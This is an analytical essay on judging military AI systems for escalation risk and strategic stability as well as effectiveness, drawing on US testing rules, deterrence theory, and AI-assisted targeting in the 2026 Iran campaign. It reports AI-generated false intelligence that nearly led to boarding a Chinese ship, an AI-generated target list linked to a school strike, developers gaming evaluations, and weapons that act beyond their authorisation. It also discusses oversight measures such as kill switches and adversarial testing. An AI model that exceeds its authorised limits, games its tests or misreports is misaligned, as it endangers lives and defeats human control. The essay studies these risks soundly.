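# Criteria for judging military AI systems on escalation and strategic stability as well as effectiveness

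## What is measured now, and what strategic stability means

Military artificial intelligence ranges from weapons that find and attack targets by themselves to software that recommends targets and plans to a commander. Armed forces judge these systems largely as they judge other equipment, by how well they do a military task, which for a weapon usually means speed, accuracy and lethality. Some analysts also want to test whether a system makes a confrontation between armed powers harder to control, which it may do even if it performs its task very well. The disagreement over that proposal is hard to follow without some knowledge of weapons testing and the theory of nuclear deterrence.

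### How a military tests a weapon

Test and evaluation is a military's formal process for checking a system before and after fielding it. In the United States, whose rules are public, the work has three overlapping parts. In developmental testing, engineers check a design against its technical requirements. In operational testing, ordinary trained troops use a production-standard example on a realistic mission, facing jamming, cyberattack and an opposing force. In live-fire testing, testers shoot at the system to learn whether it and its crew survive, and fire weapons at realistic targets to measure their effects. An agency in each service runs the operational tests and reports directly to the service's chief, while a separate Pentagon office, the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, oversees selected programmes. POGO, a watchdog group, notes that the law requires this office to test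 whether weapons are ready for combat before mass production. It cites as a warning the M16 rifle, which troops received without adequate testing before the office existed, and which failed in combat.

The Department of Defense's *DoD Instruction 5000.98* (2024) defines four qualities that the tests must establish. Operational effectiveness is the degree to which a unit equipped with the system can carry out its missions despite enemy interference, crowded airwaves and legal restrictions on airspace and frequencies. Suitability is whether the unit can keep the system working in the field, which includes reliability, safety, maintenance and training. Survivability is how well the system withstands enemy attack. Lethality is the degree to which a weapon can destroy, disrupt or degrade the functions a target needs for its mission, and its definition includes collateral damage, or damage beyond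 the intended target. In debates about military AI, people use "effectiveness" more loosely to mean how well a system does its military task.

The GBU-57, a 30,000-pound bomb for destroying buried bunkers, is a recent example of a weapon that passed its evaluation. The US Air Force dropped 14 of them on Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025. *Testing Shows Progress on Key Air Force Missiles and Bombs*, in Air & Space Forces Magazine, reports that the testing office found that the bombs met their release parameters, flew accurately to their aimpoints and worked as intended, and that it then took the weapon off its oversight list. These findings cover the bomb's performance, but not how Iran's government would interpret the raid or respond to it.

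Such findings rest on physical measurements. AcqNotes' *Evaluation of Operational Effectiveness & Suitability*, a guide to defence acquisition, mentions hit points, burst points and miss distances. Watson, in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*, lists the usual attributes of a lethal weapon as accuracy, range, rate of fire, payload, penetration and survivability. Speed appears in that list only as rate of fire, but Watson argues that AI has made it central, and that advantage now comes less from a bigger explosion than from sensing, deciding and acting before an opponent can adapt. The Department of Defense's test manual for AI-enabled systems, *DoD Manual 5000.101* (2024), covers speed as response time, or how quickly a system responds to its user and other inputs.

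A missile's accuracy is a distance, but the accuracy of a program that recognises targets is the share of its judgements that are right. The manual pairs this with precision (the share of flagged objects that are targets) and recall (the share of targets that the program flags). Suppose a program examines 1,000 vehicles, of which 50 are missile launchers. It flags 60, and 45 of those are launchers. Its precision is 45/60, or 75%, and its recall is 45/50, or 90%. It has made 20 mistakes, 15 false alarms and 5 misses, so its accuracy is 98%. A program that never flagged anything would be 95% accurate but would find no launchers. Each false alarm could also lead to an unintended engagement, a use of force against something the operators did not mean to attack, so a commander may care much more about precision than about accuracy.

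Under the manual, testers must also examine how often a system performs unintended tasks, whether users can predict and interpret its actions, and whether they can recognise unexpected behaviour in time to react. The system should be "governable", which includes the ability to disengage or deactivate it when it misbehaves. American testing therefore already overlaps in part with the stability criteria. But the measures listed in the manual concern the system, its operators and the attacks it must withstand, and do not include a rival government's reaction.

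A congressional watchdog found that Pentagon AI projects do not always closely follow the department's own guidelines (Eisner 2026, *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows*). Wallin (2025), of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, warns that technical measures of a component or system may not reflect how it performs in operations.

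### Autonomous weapons and decision support

An autonomous weapon system is a weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further human action. The Pentagon's directive on the subject uses nearly the same words. According to the Congressional Research Service (2025), some analysts put Israel's Harpy in this class. The Harpy is a loitering munition, a drone that circles over an area until it detects a radar and then dives into the radar, and its manufacturer describes it as fully autonomous. Whether a weapon meets the definition depends on the operator's role in choosing the target, not on how sophisticated the weapon is. Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* explains that the Pentagon calls a weapon semi-autonomous if an operator has already selected the target or a specific group of targets.

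A decision-support system analyses information or recommends targets and plans, and leaves the formal decision to a person. The Maven Smart System is the prominent American example; all US combatant commands use it, according to Defense One's *Maven is becoming the Pentagon's everything app* (2026). *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) describes it as a data-fusion and decision-support program that identifies priority targets and helps choose the weapons to attack them. During the US air campaign against Iran that began in February 2026, commanders used Maven, with Anthropic's language model Claude working inside it, to generate and rank roughly 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. The figure comes from *AI and the Risks of Tearing Down an Old System* (Kane and Chaudhry, 2026), which puts the tempo at more than double that of the opening phase of the 2003 invasion of Iraq.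 A source familiar with Claude's military uses told CBS News that people still drove the targeting process.

The figure of a thousand targets a day measures the speed of Maven, which does not itself fire weapons. Maven also shows how quickly the military's use of AI can outpace its testing rules. *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), another Washington think tank, lists generative AI among Maven's functions. The Department of Defense manual, as issued in December 2024, excluded generative AI until procedures for testing it were mature enough.

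The line between autonomous weapons and decision-support systems is disputed. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* argues that software that fuses sensor feeds and selects targets is itself a weapon system, regardless of which drone or missile delivers the force. The distinction is still useful for thinking about failure, because an autonomous weapon can open fire when nobody wanted it to, while a decision-support system causes harm through the person who acts on its advice.

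### Crisis stability and arms-race stability

Strategic stability is a condition in which rival powers have little reason to strike first or to race for new arms. The term comes from nuclear strategy and has never had one agreed meaning. Acton's *Reclaiming Strategic Stability* (2013) cites three senses listed by Edward Warner, a US arms-control negotiator. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader sense is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear powers, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations. *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025), a comparison of national interpretations, still takes the narrow sense as its baseline. In June 1990, Washington and Moscow agreed on a similar definition, the lack of incentives for a nuclear strike (Troitskiy 2021).

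Crisis stability is the part of strategic stability that exists when neither side in a confrontation feels pressure to strike first. Thomas Schelling explained in 1960 how that pressure arises. If a first strike would destroy much of the enemy's arsenal, each side has reason to fear one, and that fear gives even a government that wants no war a reason to strike first.

Invented numbers can illustrate the mechanism. Suppose a country loses 100 if it is struck first, 80 if it strikes first and absorbs a weakened reply, and nothing if there is no war. A government that puts the chance of an enemy attack at *p* expects to lose 100*p* by waiting and 80 by attacking, so attacking looks better only when *p* exceeds 0.8. If both sides then acquire a weapon that disarms the enemy more thoroughly, so that the loss from striking first falls to 40, the threshold falls to 0.4. Each government can see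 that the other's threshold has also fallen, so it raises its own estimate of *p*, even though neither side's underlying aims have changed.

Arms-race stability exists when neither side feels that it must enlarge or improve its forces for fear of what a rival's first strike could do to them. Acton treats this and crisis stability as one phenomenon on different timescales. A state afraid of a disarming attack might fire within minutes, raise its alert level within hours, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. According to Acton, Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba in 1962 partly because he had learned that the Americans had examined a first-strike plan the summer before.

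Strategic stability does not concern nuclear weapons alone. Acton also counts conventional weapons that could destroy an opponent's nuclear forces or its ability to operate them. The Brookings Institution (2024) glossary, which US experts compiled for an unofficial dialogue with Chinese counterparts on military AI, defines strategic stability without mentioning nuclear weapons, as an impermanent condition in which neither side has a rational incentive to start using military force against the other. Debates about military AI need something like this broader definition, because a target-recognition program or a drone may matter in a crisis between nuclear powers even if it is not part of a nuclear weapon.

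According to Acton's history, Cold War analysts put great effort into mathematical models of nuclear exchanges, partly because silo hardness and missile accuracy were easy to quantify. The models left out emotion, bad advice, misperception and poor communication, which were not easy to quantify. Schelling argued that once relations are badly strained, for whatever reason, the forces on each side can make it easier or harder to hold back. He did not claim that weapons cause wars by themselves.

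### Deliberate, inadvertent and accidental escalation

Escalation is a rise in the intensity or scope of a conflict. In the Brookings Institution glossary's definition, the rise must also cross, or provoke a response that crosses, a threshold that at least one participant considers significant. These thresholds depend on perception, so the two sides may set them differently. In 1995, during NATO's air campaign against the Bosnian Serb army, planners chose Tomahawk cruise missiles for an air-defence target simply because the missiles suited the job. But Serb leaders saw the first use of cruise missiles as a major escalation.

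Escalation is deliberate when a government crosses a threshold more or less knowingly because it expects to gain. Germany did this in the First World War when it began unrestricted submarine warfare, hoping to cripple the British economy. Escalation is inadvertent when a government intends the act but does not foresee its effect. In 1950, United Nations forces advanced into North Korea after their commanders and governments had dismissed the possibility of Chinese intervention. Chinese leaders found the advance intolerable and sent in their army. Escalation is accidental when nobody intended the act. On 24 August 1940, a small force of German bombers hit London by mistake. The Royal Air Force raided Berlin the following night, which contributed to Germany's decision to bomb British cities through the winter.

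The Brookings glossary groups inadvertent and accidental escalation together as "unintentional", but it is useful to separate them because their remedies differ. A threat may deter a government from a step it is considering, but it doesn't prevent inadvertent escalation, where the government fails to grasp what its step means to a rival. Preventing that requires better knowledge of the rival, while preventing accidents requires reliable equipment and well-drilled crews. An AI system can cause an accident by malfunctioning, but even one that works as designed can escalate inadvertently by crossing a threshold that only the rival recognizes.

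CNAS (2024) cautions that inadvertent wars, which begin without policymakers' authorisation, have been rare in history, although incidents can make a crisis worse.

### An interceptor that passes its tests

A hypothetical coastal state buys an automated air-defence battery. In trials, the battery distinguishes military aircraft from airliners 99% of the time, fires within four seconds of confirming a target and destroys 48 of 50 test drones. It enters service with excellent marks for speed, accuracy and lethality. During a tense dispute, a neighbour sends a reconnaissance aircraft a few kilometres across the boundary to see which radars switch on, as it has many times before. The government would have let the aircraft pass, escorted it with a fighter and protested the next morning. But the crew has set the battery to engage any military aircraft that crosses the boundary and ignores a radio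 warning. The battery identifies the aircraft correctly, fires within four seconds and hits it.

The engagement is a success by every measure used in the trials. The neighbour has lost its airmen and cannot tell whether the capital ordered the shot. It disperses its mobile missiles to avoid losing them on the ground, and the coastal state's warning software classifies the dispersal as preparation for an attack. Both governments raise their estimates of *p*. Whether the escalation was accidental or inadvertent depends on whose intentions count, because the crew meant the battery to fire on such aircraft and the cabinet did not. If the same aircraft had been carrying a bomb for the capital, those four seconds would have saved lives, and a slower battery would have failed.

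Four proposed stability criteria address the parts of this story that the trials left out:

- Staying within authorised limits means that a system acts only in the area, at the times, against the targets and under the rules that a commander has permitted.
- Time to stop is the delay between a system starting to do something unwanted and its actually ceasing.
- Resistance to cascading interactions is a system's tendency not to start or prolong a chain in which one automated system's action triggers another's.
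- Preserved human intervention means that a person can really understand, refuse, change or halt what a system does before it is irreversible.

Applying them takes some judgement even in an invented case. The battery followed the rule its crew had set, so on a literal reading it stayed within its authorised limits.

Analysts disagree about how to use such criteria. Some would judge a system by effectiveness first, arguing that a weapon that fails at its task protects nobody. Others would add the four criteria to the tests a system must pass before and after fielding. A third group agrees that stability matters but objects to scoring it system by system, because it depends on how rival governments, their doctrines and their whole forces interact.

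## The case for judging by effectiveness first

People who would judge military AI by effectiveness first can accept the story of the air-defence battery and still reject the four stability criteria. They think the fault lay in the crew's orders, and that a slower or less accurate battery would have made the country easier to bomb without correcting those orders. They argue that a capable force discourages attack, that delay in fielding one is dangerous, that accurate weapons make fewer mistakes, and that commanders already reject equipment they cannot trust. If so, a separate stability test adds nothing and may do harm. The US government adopted much of this view as policy in 2026 and fought a war with AI-assisted targeting the same year, so there is now some evidence against which to test the argument.

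### Capability as a deterrent

A government deters an attack by convincing a rival that it would lose more than it gained by attacking. An air defence that destroys 48 of 50 drones reduces what the rival can gain, and a force that adopts such systems late may fail to deter a war it could have prevented. According to Al Majalla's *From development to doctrine*, the Pentagon now regards delay in adopting AI as a strategic risk to readiness and deterrence. At a Council on Foreign Relations discussion of the Iran war, one panellist thought the scale and pace of the AI-assisted strikes had shown other militaries how useful the tools were.

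Autonomy might also be a deterrent in itself. Ved Shinde, in the Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race*, retells a thought experiment by Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official. In it, the American ships blockading Cuba in 1962 carry weapons that fire automatically on any Soviet ship crossing the line, and Moscow knows this. Moscow alone would then decide whether to start the fighting. The problem Horowitz sees is convincing Moscow that the weapons would fire automatically. Moscow might take the warning for a bluff, and a government can't display a targeting program's settings the way it can display a missile. The weapons might also fire by mistake.

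A rival may also believe in the capability and draw the wrong conclusion from it. Software that finds radar sites quickly can help find mobile missile launchers, which revives the pressure to strike first. Capability therefore deters most safely when it protects its owner's forces without threatening the other side's ability to retaliate. A score for speed or accuracy doesn't measure whether a system meets that condition. American superiority also didn't prevent retaliation in 2026. Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, told Congress that Iranian drones and missiles targeted commercial data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain early in the war (Stanley 2026, *Written Statement for the Record*).

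### Delay as the greater danger

The Department of War (2026), as the administration now calls the Department of Defense, gives the bluntest official version of the argument about delay in its AI strategy of 9 January. In it, Secretary of War Pete Hegseth wrote that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He did not estimate either risk. The strategy does not define alignment, which usually means how well an AI system's behavior matches the intentions of the people responsible for it.

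The strategy set up seven "pace-setting projects", ranging from Swarm Forge, which tries out ways of fighting with and against AI, to GenAI.mil, which gives the department's three million staff commercial AI models. Stanley's office must report every month on each project's deployment velocity (roughly, how fast a capability reaches its users) and operational cycle time (roughly, how long a military task takes from start to finish). Hegseth also wants the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, and made this a primary criterion for buying them.

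Hegseth listed test and evaluation among the "blockers" to eliminate, alongside slow contracting and hiring, and created a Barrier Removal Board that can waive any requirement not set by statute. In a speech at SpaceX that month, he said that the department now treats barriers such as testing as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences", Lopez reports in *War Department 'SWAT Team' Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development*. The board cannot waive the operational testing that Congress requires before mass production of a weapon, but it can waive requirements in the department's own manuals, including the one for testing AI-enabled systems.

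It makes sense to count delay as a risk, because a unit without a drone defence suffers losses that don't appear in any test report. Whether delay is the greater risk depends on the circumstances. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a new program would save ten soldiers a month in wartime, that testing it takes six months, and that without testing there is a one-in-five chance of a hidden fault that would kill 100. In the middle of a war, waiting would lead to 60 deaths and skipping the tests to an expected 20, so the army should field the program at once. In peacetime, with a 5% chance of war during the six months, waiting would lead to at most three expected deaths. But the fault may stay in the program for as long as the army uses it. If the chance of war over that whole period is 30%, skipping the tests would lead to six expected deaths, and the army should wait.

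Hegseth told officials to approach such trade-offs "as if we were at war", which amounts to assuming the first case. The assumption had some merit, since the United States attacked Iran seven weeks later. But it is much harder to defend as a standing rule for every system, including those meant for a confrontation with China or Russia that may never happen.

The strategy's answer to hidden faults is for teams to give operators software early, gather feedback within days and push out corrections, so that a fault lasts weeks instead of years. This should work well for faults that show up in daily use, such as a program that mislabels trucks, but it works badly for a fault that appears only in a crisis between nuclear powers, because such crises are rare and the first one might do irreparable damage.

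### What the adoption figures count

Deployment velocity would rise even if the department quickly fielded a bad program, and much of the published evidence of success has the same weakness. The Pentagon claims a 1,775% increase in its use of AI, but Rogelberg (2026), in *The Pentagon claims a 1,775% boost in AI use is paying off*, notes that fewer than half of its employees use the technology and that nobody has yet shown whether the resulting work is any good. The evidence in Stanley's testimony that Maven succeeded in the Iran war includes a fourfold increase in users and an eightfold increase in daily data consumption. Breaking Defense's *‘Insatiable appetite’ for AI* adds that peak daily use, measured in tokens (the pieces of text a language model processes), rose by 4,425%. When the publication asked what this activity had produced, the Pentagon declined to give specific examples from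 the war.

Hegseth's strategy also calls for "mission impact" metrics, and ties future funding mainly to these and to usage. The pace-setting projects were due to hold their first demonstrations by July, which could have provided some evidence of impact. Kane and Chaudhry wrote in August that the department had missed that deadline and had made no statement about the projects' status.

The policy has since spread beyond the Pentagon. On 5 June, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which covers AI across the military and intelligence agencies. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes it as a decisive shift in priority from cautious governance to speed of adoption. That fairly describes the emphasis, but one of the memorandum's four pillars is assurance, under which agencies must ensure that their AI is reliable,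 robust, steerable and controllable. Controllability means being able to monitor and correct what a system does, which overlaps with two of the stability criteria, time to stop and human intervention. However, the definition sets no time limit for correction, and the memorandum does not require agencies to assess how a rival might react to a system. Trump also ordered an update within 90 days to Directive 3000.09, the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons.

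Kane and Chaudhry object that the memorandum names no office responsible for assurance and directs no money to it. This is slightly too harsh, because Trump gave the Secretary of War (acting through the director of the National Security Agency) and the Director of National Intelligence 120 days to submit standard methods for testing AI. But standard testing methods do not by themselves create an office that can refuse a system.

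The planned Autonomous Warfare Command applies the same philosophy to drones. Hegseth announced it on 30 September as a way to speed up the adoption of autonomous and robotic equipment in every service. *U.S. creates new Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) quotes his view that the war in Ukraine shows no single type of drone wins wars and a military needs a system built to adapt. The interim team, Project Agincourt, promised in October to measure success by how fast an operational problem gets a scalable solution in the field, according to *Pentagon's Project Agincourt Unveils Roadmap for Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026). This is better than counting users, since a product that does not work is not a solution, but it still measures time. The team's leaders also wrote that "urgency does not excuse imprecision".

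As of early December, the Autonomous Warfare Command is still mostly a plan. A memo of 30 November gives the Pentagon until 7 January to send Trump its choice of commander and sets 1 October 2027 as the date for initial operations (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). A new combatant command needs authorisation from Congress, although according to the memo Hegseth can delegate existing powers if legislation does not come. The start-up money depends on a budget bill that may not pass (Myers, 2026, *Funding, force-structure issues could hinder Hegseth’s new autonomous command*). The command's approved mission, which does not mention escalation, is to build cheap unmanned forces quickly and to win "the cost exchange", meaning that the enemy should spend more on stopping a weapon than the weapon costs.

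### Speed and strategy in Operation Epic Fury

The Iran campaign, which the Pentagon named Operation Epic Fury, is the best evidence so far of how AI affects targeting speed. It is weaker evidence for the January strategy, because the Maven programme began in 2017, before the strategy existed.

Much of Maven's advantage comes from removing clerical work. Drew Cukor, the programme's founding director, recalled that analysts once spent about 97% of their time gathering data and 3% analysing it. CSIS says Maven puts the data on a single map, where computer-vision models mark possible targets. An algorithm then ranks the aircraft or weapons that could strike each target, allowing for distance, time and fuel, and the user can order the strike from the same screen. In exercises in 2023 and 2024, an Army targeting team of about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of the team of more than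 2,000 from the 2003 invasion of Iraq. CSIS estimates that the first day's thousand targets were ten times as many as would have been possible before Maven.

For that figure, Kane and Chaudhry count the targets that commanders generated and ranked with Maven and Claude, whereas CSIS counts those that Maven helped to strike. General Dan Caine, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said the opening strikes were the result of months, and in some cases years, of planning against "this particular target set" (IANS's *US reveals scale of multi-domain Iran strikes*). Maven therefore probably helped staff to sort and update a list that planners had largely prepared, and to match weapons to the targets on it. It evidently did not discover a thousand unknown targets in a day. That is still a large gain in speed, and American forces struck more than 13,000 targets over 38 days.

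Stanley told Congress that the question was no longer "whether it works". That seems right for the narrow task of producing and processing targets, but not for the war as a whole. John Arquilla, a long-time defence analyst, concludes that strategic air power, even with AI's help, "failed yet again", and blames the American military's obsession with tempo for many of the campaign's errors (Arquilla 2026, *The Latest Chapter In American Military Muddling*). Klare reports that the White House counted more than 2,000 command-and-control targets, 1,500 air-defence targets and 1,450 industrial targets. These are counts of what the United States hit, and they don't show that Iran's government did what Washington wanted.

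A defender of Maven could answer that its job was to find targets and that it is not to blame for aims that bombing could not achieve. That is a reasonable defense, but it means accepting that targeting output does not measure success in war. Even in purely military terms, faster targeting can shift the shortage elsewhere, such as to munitions. Stanley said in September that the war had revealed the need for a better way to plan operations against a 90-day picture of the munitions inventory, according to Defense One. A commander who can strike a thousand targets a day also needs to know how many days the missiles will last and what will be left to deter other adversaries.

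### Accuracy and the number of mistakes

Effectiveness and stability align best on accuracy. An unintended engagement can start an accidental escalation, so a weapon that makes fewer of them is also safer in a crisis. Better navigation would have kept the German bombers away from London on 24 August 1940. Supporters of autonomous weapons add that machines do not tire or act from rage or revenge, and that engineers can train them to avoid civilians. According to Breaking Defense, Stanley makes a similar argument for decision-support systems, which is that people and machines both err but can catch each other's mistakes.

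The argument holds for each strike but not necessarily for a whole campaign. A staff that approved 100 strikes a day with a 4% error rate would make four mistakes a day. If software halved the error rate to 2% but raised the pace to 1,000 strikes a day, the staff would make 20. If the target list is fixed and the software only helps the staff get through it sooner, the total number of mistakes falls by half. If faster targeting encourages commanders to strike more, the total may rise even though each decision is more reliable. Published figures on Epic Fury do not show which of these happened, because the Pentagon has released strike counts but no error rate.

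Accuracy can mean choosing the right target as well as hitting it, as the worst known mistake of the campaign shows. On 28 February, an American cruise missile strike hit a primary school in the Iranian city of Minab. Counts of the dead range from 150 to at least 175, most of them children. According to Klare, a preliminary assessment by US Central Command found that intelligence maps still showed the site as part of a military base, and that it had reached an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. Officials told the *New York Times* that human error was a more likely cause than new technology. Arquilla blames the tempo for leaving no time to check recent satellite images. AI's part in the strike remains unclear, but better missile guidance would not have corrected the outdated maps.

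### Whether commanders' distrust is test enough

The remaining argument is that the military already has people with strong reasons to reject a dangerous system. Commanders answer for what their units do, and their own troops stand closest to a weapon that misfires. Commanders will therefore want a weapon to stay within its orders and stop when told, and American testing already covers part of this. On this view, a separate stability test would repeat that work and give another office a veto. It might also create new weaknesses, because an enemy can try to trigger a device for halting a weapon remotely. NSPM-11 accordingly requires agencies to ensure that no company or adversary can disable an AI system on which American forces depend.

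Kane and Chaudhry accept the premise about trust but use it to argue against the policy of speed. They argue that operators learn to distrust a model if nobody has mapped how it fails, and then bypass it in the field. Compressing the evaluation to meet a 30-day deadline would therefore produce a system that the force owns but does not use. By May the Pentagon had gone from one supplier of advanced AI on its most highly classified networks to eight, and they say that evaluation staff and facilities had not grown to match. In this sense, weak safety thresholds are a military problem before they are an ethical one. An army that discovers a fault in combat has to fight with the faulty system or without it, and may already have trained its people and cut its older equipment on the assumption that the system would work.

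This is an inference about how soldiers behave, and Kane and Chaudhry themselves describe the opposite danger. Language models produce fluent recommendations with exact coordinates, which may lead operators to trust them too much. If undue distrust and undue trust are both common, soldiers' distrust is a poor test of a system, since they will reject some sound systems and accept some persuasive bad ones. Troops also can't always refuse what they are given, as when soldiers had to fight with the inadequately tested M16.

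Better ordinary testing would fix much of this, and a supporter of effectiveness could demand it without mentioning strategic stability. It would not have helped with the coastal battery, though. The crew had good reasons to trust the battery, and the most important consequence was the neighbour's decision to disperse its missiles, which was made in a headquarters that testers had no access to.

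## The case for adding stability criteria

Supporters of stability criteria think that effectiveness tests routinely leave out the most serious harms, as the battery's trials did. The tests score single engagements, but the worst harms are rare, fall partly on other countries and arise from interactions between systems that nobody tests together. A force that improves only what it measures will therefore accept too much risk of these harms, even if all its officers are careful.

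### Rare and shared harms

Militaries usually measure lethality one platform or munition at a time, but Watson argues that AI has made this a poor guide to danger. When software links many sensors and weapons, a small data error or misread signal can spread through the whole network. The speed that makes each engagement more precise also leaves leaders less time to deliberate, send signals and correct mistakes.

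A lawful, accurate strike can still do strategic harm that a hit rate doesn't measure, such as angering a country whose support a peace settlement needs or splitting a coalition. Summers (2026), in *The AI-Assisted Strategic Own Goal in the Kill Chain*, describes British targeting doctrine, in which a legal adviser says whether the force could lawfully strike a target and a policy adviser says whether it should.

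An ordinary error score can badly understate the danger of a mistake, as an incident from the Iran war shows. *Human oversight won’t solve AI warfare’s risks* (Keating, 2026) summarises a CNN story in which American forces prepared to board a Chinese ship because an intelligence report said it was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. An analyst had used AI to produce the report, which was "entirely false". Military aircraft were already in the air when someone found the mistake, and one of CNN's sources believed that the incident had almost started a war. A test of the software would count this as one misidentified cargo, no worse than a mislabelled truck. It is not known exactly how the analyst used AI or how the mistake was found, so the story doesn't prove that a stability test would have prevented the incident.

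To use invented numbers, suppose the coastal state can set its battery to fire at once instead of waiting 30 seconds for an officer. The faster setting saves it 6 units of loss a year from real attacks, but adds 0.2 percentage points to the yearly chance of a war that neither government wants, in which each country would lose 2,000 units. The trials measure only the gain of 6. The state's own expected loss from the added risk is 0.2% of 2,000, or 4, so the faster setting is still worthwhile for a government that knows the risk but cares only about its own people. The neighbour also has an expected loss of 4, which brings the two countries' combined expected loss to 8, more than the gain of 6.

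The neighbour might install the same battery on the same setting. If each battery treats the other's shot as an attack, the added chance of war might be 1 percentage point a year, rather than the 0.4 from adding the two risks. Each country would then gain 6 and expect to lose 20. Both ministries would still have excellent trial results, because each tested its battery without the other one present.

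Better information would solve part of this problem. The neighbour loses 16 and gains 6 by buying its battery, so a ministry that understood the interaction would not field it. But information alone would not dissuade the coastal state, which has a net gain of 2 when it is the only one with a fast battery. Changing its decision would require an agreement between the two governments, or a government that counts its neighbour's losses.

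An added risk of 0.2 percentage points a year amounts to one extra war in 500 years, which no trial could detect. Supporters therefore propose measuring observable behavior that might lead to such a war, like a weapon acting outside its orders or taking too long to stop. This is the usual approach to rare disasters, but nobody has shown how well these measures predict escalation between states.

Nobody knows the size of the added risk either. If it were 0.02 points instead of 0.2, the two countries together would lose 0.8 to gain 6, and the faster setting would be the right choice. The argument shows that effectiveness scores omit this risk, but not that the risk is large. Its claim about incentives is better supported. Commanders have much less reason to reject a weapon that alarms a foreign headquarters than one that might misfire among their own troops. The Pentagon's monthly reports on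 AI adoption measure speed, so officials have a reason to improve speed first.

Developers would still be tempted to optimize for test scores if stability were added as a criterion. Chateigner (2026), in *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Military Operations*, argues that developers can already game the evaluation of military AI, and proposes hostile audits with benchmarks that the developer has not seen. Stability tests would need such audits too.

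### Who proposed which criterion

No known document states all four criteria together. They come from separate proposals by officers, academics and advocacy groups, several of whom were more concerned with reliability or law than with strategic stability. The proposals share an interest in how systems behave. *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications* (2025) explicitly argues that oversight should depend on how a system functions, not on labels such as "autonomous". It gives the example of an autonomous patrol that escalates on an ambiguous signal without human authorisation.

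Browne and Bailey (2025) write in *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* that a loitering munition must respect no-strike zones and ceasefires, and must not "creatively" look for targets outside its authorisation. Annett and Giordano, in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence in Armed Conflict*, want developers to specify limits for each function, because a drone that navigates by itself need not be free to choose its targets. In *The Alliance Has No Common Answer To A Machine-Speed Question*, Oktenli (2026) asks whose rule applies when two NATO members share an autonomous system but set different thresholds for lethal action. As a first step, Oktenli proposes that each state declare its threshold in a machine-readable form.

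The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons offers a precedent for judging a system by how long it takes to stop. *Regulating human control over autonomous systems* (2020) notes that the directive lets an operator override a weapon that fails to complete its engagement within the intended time, but gives no specific guidance on how to do so. Annett and Giordano call for mission cutoffs and for human intervention that is "functionally immediate". Browne and Bailey want a fallback or "kill switch" in place before a system enters service. Checking for one would show that someone can stop the system, but not how quickly.

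The idea of guarding against cascades comes partly from finance. In the Flash Crash of May 2010, American share prices plunged and recovered within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to one another. Stock exchanges afterwards introduced circuit breakers that pause trading in a share when its price moves too sharply. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, an American research centre, proposes a military equivalent that would automatically restrict what AI systems may do once fighting passes a preset intensity. The comparison is imperfect because an army, unlike an exchange that can halt buyers and sellers together, can halt only its own machines, and an enemy may attack during the pause.

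Human intervention is the oldest of the four ideas and the only one with a settled place in policy. According to *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026), US policy requires designers of autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". CNAS (2021) built seven principles around preserving that judgement and avoiding loss of control. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Hands on the Trigger* (2026) goes further and calls on Congress to set a legal minimum of human involvement. The advocacy group argues that military effectiveness depends on such involvement. Summers similarly calls good oversight a source of strategic advantage. If they are right, some stability criteria would reduce a force's effectiveness less than the effectiveness-first camp fears.

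### From components to rivalries

Browne and Bailey's proposal is the closest to a complete scheme. It began as a criticism of technology readiness levels, the Pentagon's scale for rating how mature a technology is. The scale runs from 1, when researchers have observed the basic principles, to 9, when the finished system has worked successfully in operations. It suits hardware, which tends to fail in predictable and repeatable ways. But a target-recognition program can reach level 7 by working as a prototype in a realistic setting, and then fail in fog or against unfamiliar camouflage. The scale also does not explicitly account for the quality of the training data, how transparent the model is or whether its users trust it.

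In place of a single ladder, Browne and Bailey propose five gates, each with its own minimum standard:

- Alignment is how closely the system follows its commanders' goals and rules of engagement. Testers would look for forbidden actions across many scenarios.
- Justified confidence rests on error rates under stress, in unfamiliar conditions and in interaction with people and other systems.
- Governance covers audits, accountability, monitoring after fielding and the means of shutting the system down.
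- Data readiness is whether the training and test data suit the mission.
- Human readiness is whether users have the training, procedures and well-founded trust to work with the system.

These gates overlap with all four stability criteria, but only partly with the one on cascades. Checking that a drone works reliably alongside other systems is easier than finding out whether it would provoke an opponent's systems. Browne and Bailey accept that nobody can fully assure alignment, that deciding how much assurance is enough is partly a value judgement, and that a single system may need thousands of simulated sorties.

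The stakes are highest in nuclear command, control and communications, the network that warns of an attack and carries orders to nuclear forces. The American network has more than 200 components, and simple forms of AI already work in some early-warning sensors. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* proposes three groups of tests, led by the Pentagon's AI office and US Strategic Command. Testers would measure how often a model confidently produces false information, using data like those it would process in service. They would watch operators use the system while tired, distracted or under pressure, to see whether they defer to it too readily. They would also attack the model and its operators together, for example by feeding the model inputs designed to distort its warnings.

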